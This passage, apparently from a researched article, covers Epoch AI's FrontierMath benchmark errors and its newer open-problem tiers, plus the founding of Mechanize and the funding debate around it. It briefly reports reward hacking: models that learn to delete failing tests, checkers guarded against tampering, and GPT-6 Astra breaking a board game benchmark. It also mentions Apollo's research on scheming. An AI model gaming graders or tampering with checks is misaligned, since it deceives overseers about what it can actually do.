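- The Tier 4 holdout results need to be recalculated. If more of the faulty problems were among OpenAI's 28 than among the withheld 20, that alone could explain why its models did worse on the 28.
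- The benchmark did not last nearly as long as people expected. Epoch AI had written that some Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades, but models had solved them all within 14 months of the tier's launch.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model can do research. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. Finding such a paper is a useful research skill, but the problem was meant to test a different one. Another problem's author thought models were failing it because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. The same habit would have earned full marks on a problem where the assumption happened to be true.

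### Problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI now describes FrontierMath as a program with three parts: Tiers 1–4, Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős. The two newer parts use questions that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them, so they have no official answers that could contain errors.

Each problem in Open Problems requires an answer that a computer can check, such as a graph or a polynomial with particular properties. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems when Epoch AI first tested it. It made some new observations about one of them, but the problem's author had expected these and considered them fairly uninteresting. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved one of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and another version of GPT-5.4 then solved it too.

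*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes several weaknesses of the format. It can't include most open questions in mathematics, because they require a proof of a general statement. Some of the checking programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of a full proof. The programs are also hard to write, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two of the problems because their programs didn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough. A program can confirm that an object works, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the 50 problems have no solution of the required kind, so the highest possible score is unknown.

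FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of these weaknesses by requiring formal proofs. Its problems come from a catalog of questions posed or popularized by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalog, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult problems still open in August 2026. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

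Each problem is a statement in Lean, a proof-checking language. A model can prove or disprove the statement, so false conjectures can also be used as problems. The model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours to work. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checks that the model proved exactly the given statement and didn't assume the result or tamper with the checker.

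At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. The Astra run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts with larger budgets, which help because a score of 2 against 0 would normally be weak evidence that one model is better than another. Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so its success wasn't luck. It also solved three more problems at least once. Finding all five solutions cost more than $220,000, an average of at least $44,000 each, because most of the money went on failed attempts.

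One of the extra solutions disproved a conjecture from 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every choice of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n positive integers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

Astra also solved this problem during the official run, but Epoch AI didn't count the solution. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI had calculated costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. At Astra's actual prices, the solution cost $405. Epoch AI explained the mistake, recalculated the cost of every attempt and kept the score at 2. OpenAI didn't provide a comparable account of its spending for o3's December 2024 score.

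The benchmark's main drawback is that writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. A low score may therefore mean that a model found a proof but couldn't write it in Lean within the budget.

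Lean can verify a proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement matches what Erdős asked. Fifty of the statements came from a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. An error in a formal statement would be as damaging as a wrong official answer in Tier 4, but outsiders can look for errors because all 68 statements are public.

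People and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by October 29, 2026, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's mass release of proofs that month. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems in that release, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. The model had fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of the 4,000. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimated to cost $100 to $1,000.

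That success rate is about twice Astra's on the benchmark, and the cost per result is broadly similar. The two aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ and only 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. The extra work of formalization may explain part of the difference.

The 17 solutions may end up in the training data of future models. Epoch AI can then compare those models on the problems still unsolved at their training cutoffs. There would be 51 such problems if no more were solved, but the number will shrink as models improve. None of the models tested by late October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so their scores are not affected.

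### Reviewing other people's benchmarks

Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews in October 2026 to give readers a consistent source of information about the quality of AI tests. Stewart explains in the institute's newsletter that the project audits benchmarks and lets users filter them by verdict: verified, flawed, or not enough information. The last category is useful because a benchmark with private questions may be sound even if outsiders cannot confirm it.

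Epoch AI is well placed to review other benchmarks after finding so many errors in its own test, and its method of using models to flag suspect questions for experts should work on them too. But Epoch AI also makes benchmarks, so it is reviewing its competitors. A review is easiest to trust when it identifies the faulty questions, so that the benchmark's authors can dispute them. Epoch AI's own tests also still need repairs. The newsletter that announced the reviews also reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break its board game benchmark.

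## The staff who left to found Mechanize

Epoch AI needs people who can write hard tasks that software can grade and models can't cheat on, a skill that companies training AI will also pay a lot for. On April 17, 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, and two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a startup to sell that skill. They said its products would enable "the full automation of the economy".

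The three founders didn't all leave at once. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch AI "for another month or so". In June, Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI that Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize. One more employee must therefore have joined the founders, though Sevilla didn't say who. The four departures were a big loss for an institute that had about 23 people at the end of 2024.

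### What Mechanize sells

Mechanize builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces for AI models. According to Mechanize's job advertisement *Software Engineering Intern*, each task consists of a prompt, an environment and an automated grader. If the task is to fix a bug in an online shop, for example, the prompt describes the bug, the environment contains the shop's code and the tools to change it, and the grader is a program that tests whether the shop now works.

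An AI company has its model attempt the task many times, and the grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. In one common method, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the computer subtracts the average from each score. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts get +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

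A useful task is therefore one that the model solves only some of the time. As models improve, old tasks become too easy, and AI companies need new ones.

The grader is the hardest part to get right. If a model can pass by deleting the test that its code fails, training will teach it to delete tests. One Mechanize engineer takes about a week to build a task and spends most of the effort on making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), which cites RuntimeWire.

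In Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering*, the founders predicted that a shortage of realistic environments would soon hold back this kind of training, and said they wanted to remove that bottleneck. One of their ideas for making tasks in bulk is "replication training", in which a model has to reproduce an existing program, and tests check whether the copy behaves the same way. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* acknowledges two weaknesses of this method: good tests take a lot of engineering work, and programmers seldom need to copy a program exactly.

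AI companies can also use environments to test models without training them. In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, a benchmark that gives a model 24 hours to write from scratch an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console (智东西, *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年*, 2026).

### From an $18 trillion market to a deal with Google

In their founding statement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the potential market "absurdly large". They wrote that workers earn a total of about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. These figures are a poor guide to what Mechanize could earn, because competition would probably push the price of automated work far below the wages it replaced, and Mechanize sells only one of the inputs to that work. Fortune (2026) put the global reinforcement learning market at roughly $11.6 billion, less than a thousandth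 of total US wages.

The early backers were Nat Friedman and his investing partner Daniel Gross, the Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch. Friedman already knew Besiroglu's institute because he had paid for the pilot version of FrontierMath. In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* gives this as the value after the investment, so the investors got about 1.8 percent of the company.

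The founders first promised to simulate everything people do at their jobs, including working with others and handling interruptions. A year later the company was focusing on software engineering, where a program can check much of the work. Its long-term goal was still to automate all valuable work in the economy. Mechanize describes its customers as "the leading AI labs" but doesn't name them or give its revenue on its website.

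In August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, three times the company's valuation in April. Google would hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees and get a non-exclusive license to its technology, so Mechanize could still sell it to others. Google's models had fallen behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI at coding, as SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) explained.

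Google had completed the deal by September 12, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Guive Assadi now runs what remains of Mechanize. The final price is uncertain. The $1.5 billion figure comes from anonymous sources who described the talks, and it could include license fees and salaries as well as payments to investors.

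Erdil is also at Google DeepMind now, so two people who helped build Epoch AI work for a company that it ranks and that pays it for research. Nothing suggests that either of them influences the institute's treatment of Google's models, but the connection is relevant when Epoch AI publishes a favorable result for one of those models.

### The argument over going faster

The founders believe that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase for AI systems that make great scientific discoveries. They argued that complete automation would probably cause explosive economic growth, higher living standards and goods that nobody can imagine yet. They concluded, "Our vision is to realize this potential as soon as possible."

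Besiroglu told TechCrunch that people's wages would rise, because their work would become "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". But if the company achieves its goal of AI that can do all valuable work, there will be no such roles left. He added that people also get income from rents, dividends and government welfare, but someone who owns nothing and lives under a government that doesn't redistribute much would get little from these.

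In October 2025 the founders argued in *The future of AI is already written* that the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them is a false one (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They think companies will inevitably build AI that replaces workers because it is so much more useful, so people can choose only whether to hasten its arrival or wait for others to build it. Luke Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute (Drago, 2025). He rejected the idea that technology determines the future and argued that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

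Drago replied by challenging the claim that automation is inevitable, but critics of Mechanize could accept that claim and still object. If automation is coming anyway, Mechanize can mainly change when it arrives. The founders want it to arrive earlier so that people get the benefits sooner, while their critics want more time to make AI safe and to decide who gets the income from it.

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, called Besiroglu a "traitor" and the new company "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". Effective altruists debated the launch at length. One argued that once human labor is worthless, whoever controls the AI systems gains less from trading with other people and has more reason to take their property.

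In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that founding the company made sense given the founders' beliefs, but that those beliefs were wrong. He said they expected human-level AI to be fairly far off and its problems to be easy to solve, and didn't mind some outcomes that he strongly objected to. Erdil's forecasts put full automation around 2040, which fits his description of their timelines.

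This criticism is more useful than calling someone a traitor, which implies a broken promise. Nobody has shown that Besiroglu, Erdil or Barnett promised to slow AI down. Barnett had been open about his doubts for some time, and in a recorded debate he and Erdil had laughed at some of the standard arguments about AI risk.

### Whether safety donors paid for faster AI

The most serious charge is against Epoch AI and its funders. It goes roughly like this:

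- Donors who were worried about AI risk paid for Epoch AI.
- The work gave Mechanize's founders skills, a reputation or knowledge that they then used to speed AI up.
- Speeding AI up is harmful.
- Therefore the grants did harm, or Epoch AI used them badly.

Donors worried about AI risk certainly paid for most of Epoch AI's work, since its main funder's early grants came from an AI risk program. It is less clear what they expected their money to support. The founders had promised research on when and how transformative AI would arrive, and donors got that research. But Epoch AI also raised money among effective altruists in 2023 and was still advertising jobs to them in December 2024, so it was natural for them to assume the institute shared their worries.

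One effective altruist suggested that an organization whose views change might owe its donors their unspent money. Donors to a left-wing campaign group would have a good claim to a refund if the group moved to the center halfway through a grant. The claim against Epoch AI is weaker because it provided information rather than advocacy, and a data set is just as useful to a worried donor whatever its compilers think. The claim would be stronger if Epoch AI had told donors that it would work only on projects that reduced risk, but the general support grants let it decide how to spend the money.

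Epoch AI helped prepare its staff for Mechanize. Working on FrontierMath taught them how to commission difficult problems and grade the answers automatically. Sevilla wrote in June 2025 that the institute had also piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, which is very close to what Mechanize set out to build. Besiroglu's position also gave him credibility, and press reports on Mechanize routinely introduce him as a founder of Epoch AI.

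Mechanize already had investors when its founders announced it, and Besiroglu hadn't yet left Epoch AI, so he was almost certainly raising money for the company while he was still the institute's associate director. In December 2024, four and a half months before the launch, a state filing listed him as chief executive of Epoch AI's new corporation. A founder needs some time to plan a company before resigning, but Epoch AI hasn't said when its board found out about the company or whether he stopped working on projects that could help Mechanize.

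Epoch AI couldn't have kept the departing staff's skills or reputations, but it could have kept its data and code. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked at the time whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch AI for its benchmarks. There is no public record of a transfer, a license or a payment. Sevilla said in June only that when departing staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch AI, the institute "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price".

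Anyone can download most of Epoch AI's data, so Mechanize wouldn't have needed a deal to get it. Mechanize couldn't have got the private FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI alone, because OpenAI owned them. But the unpublished work on software engineering and remote work would have been worth buying.

A fair price for that work would also have mattered legally, because US tax law penalizes officers of a charity who get its property for less than it is worth, and Besiroglu was an officer. Charities that file the full version of Form 990 must report large business transactions with current and former officers and founders, so Epoch AI's return for 2025 could show whether there was a substantial deal.

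The claim that Mechanize has sped up AI is harder to assess. In 2025 one skeptic pointed out that startups with wildly ambitious goals are common and usually fail, and saw little reason to expect Mechanize to matter. Google's interest makes that view less convincing, because a company doesn't offer such a sum unless it expects its models to improve.

But Google may only be catching up, in which case the deal changes which company leads more than how good the best models are. Other startups sell environments too. Deeptune, which simulates the work of accountants and customer support staff, raised $43 million in March 2026, nearly five times what Mechanize raised in April. If Mechanize hadn't existed, AI companies would probably have bought more from its rivals or built more themselves.

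Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* also argues that rapidly improving the quality of environments is unlikely to push AI progress above its existing trend. That limits the credit or blame Mechanize can take, but some remains, because a trend continues when many people keep improving the technology, and the founders' stated purpose was to be among them. Mechanize probably made AI progress slightly faster, by an amount too small to measure.

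Whether that is harmful depends on how dangerous AI is and how useful extra time would be, which Epoch AI can't determine from its own accounts. Even someone who considers any acceleration harmful would have to weigh that harm against several years of public data on AI, which people who want to regulate or slow AI also use. The charge shows that the grants had a downside, but not that they did more harm than good.

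### Epoch AI's answer

Epoch AI's account on X reposted the launch announcement and wished the founders luck, which one critic took as a quiet endorsement. Sevilla said he wasn't joining Mechanize and would stay on as director. He said he had started Epoch AI to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He worried about a few people gaining too much power and about humans gradually losing influence, but not much about a violent takeover by AI.

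He stressed that these were his personal views and that the staff held many others. He noted that *AI 2027*, which he disagrees with, relies heavily on Epoch AI's work.

Sevilla also said that he favored faster AI development, partly for the sake of his family and friends. He said that explosive growth in ten years instead of twenty might make a big difference to the health of his older relatives. When someone asked about a much longer delay, he replied that he wouldn't wait 100 years to cut the risk that AI turns out badly for the world from 15 percent to 1 percent, because everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting that long for a hundredfold cut in the risk, but he didn't think this was the real choice.

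Critics found this too partial for someone whose work affects everybody. One compared him to a politician, who shouldn't give his own mother's interests more weight than another voter's. A defender answered that nobody objects when politicians say they want a better world for their children, since the only way to provide one is to improve the world for other people too. The comparison works for benefits that everyone alive shares, but less well for a long delay, which is a choice between people alive now and people born later.

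In June 2025 Sevilla stated officially that Epoch AI is neutral on whether AI progress is good and isn't a company incubator. He considers it natural that some employees leave to start organizations based on very different beliefs, and said Epoch AI is happy to employ such people for as long as their plans fit its mission. This answers the accusation that Epoch AI set out to create Mechanize, but not the critics who care about what the grants led to, whatever anyone intended.

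His other example was Marius Hobbhahn, one of the seven founders, who left to create the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It also works on evaluations, methods for controlling AI systems, and governance. Like Besiroglu, Hobbhahn took the experience and reputation he had gained at Epoch AI to a new organization, but donors worried about AI risk had no reason to complain about Apollo.

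Anyone who counts Mechanize as a harm of the grants should therefore count Apollo as a benefit. The comparison also suggests that most critics objected to what Mechanize does, not to people leaving a nonprofit to start something else. One commenter made this point at the time and added that a broken promise would have been wrong whichever side it helped.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the departures, but it kept funding Epoch AI. It made its largest grant to the institute in October 2026, a month after reports that Google had completed its deal.

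The founding of Mechanize also weakens the suspicion that Epoch AI's donors filled it with people who shared their fears. Barnett and Erdil probably would not have worked there if that were true.

### What a funder could ask for

A funder that wants to avoid paying for the next Mechanize has several options, and some cost much more than others.

| Condition | What it might have done in this case | Cost |
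|---|---|---|
| The institute owns its staff's work and publishes the terms of any sale | Shown whether Mechanize got unpublished benchmarks, and for how much | Some legal work, and a buyer may want to keep the price private |
| Employees report plans for a company and stop related work | Reduced the conflict while Besiroglu and Erdil were still at Epoch AI | People may hide their plans or resign sooner |
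| Employees may not start or join an AI company for a year or two | Delayed Mechanize, if a court enforced it | California generally voids such clauses, good applicants may go elsewhere, and a broad ban could also block a group like Apollo |
| The funder can stop payments or reclaim unspent money if the leadership or purpose changes | Let Open Philanthropy reconsider in spring 2025 | Less secure jobs, and more power for a funder that already provides most of the money |
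| The institute hires only people who share the funder's concerns | Probably kept out Barnett and Erdil | Fewer people inside who would notice a mistake that the rest all share |

Choosing staff for their opinions would do the most damage to an institute that produces measurements. Giving funders a right to reclaim their money is more reasonable, but mainly for grants tied to a particular goal.

Owning the work and reporting conflicts are comparatively easy, and would have settled most of the factual questions that remain about Mechanize. A funder should also say in advance what form payment for any transferred work can take. One percent of Mechanize would have been worth $5 million at its April 2026 valuation, as much as Epoch AI spent in 2025. But Epoch AI would then have owned part of a company that sells training tasks to the developers whose models Epoch AI ranks, so a fixed fee would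 be safer even if it brought in far less.
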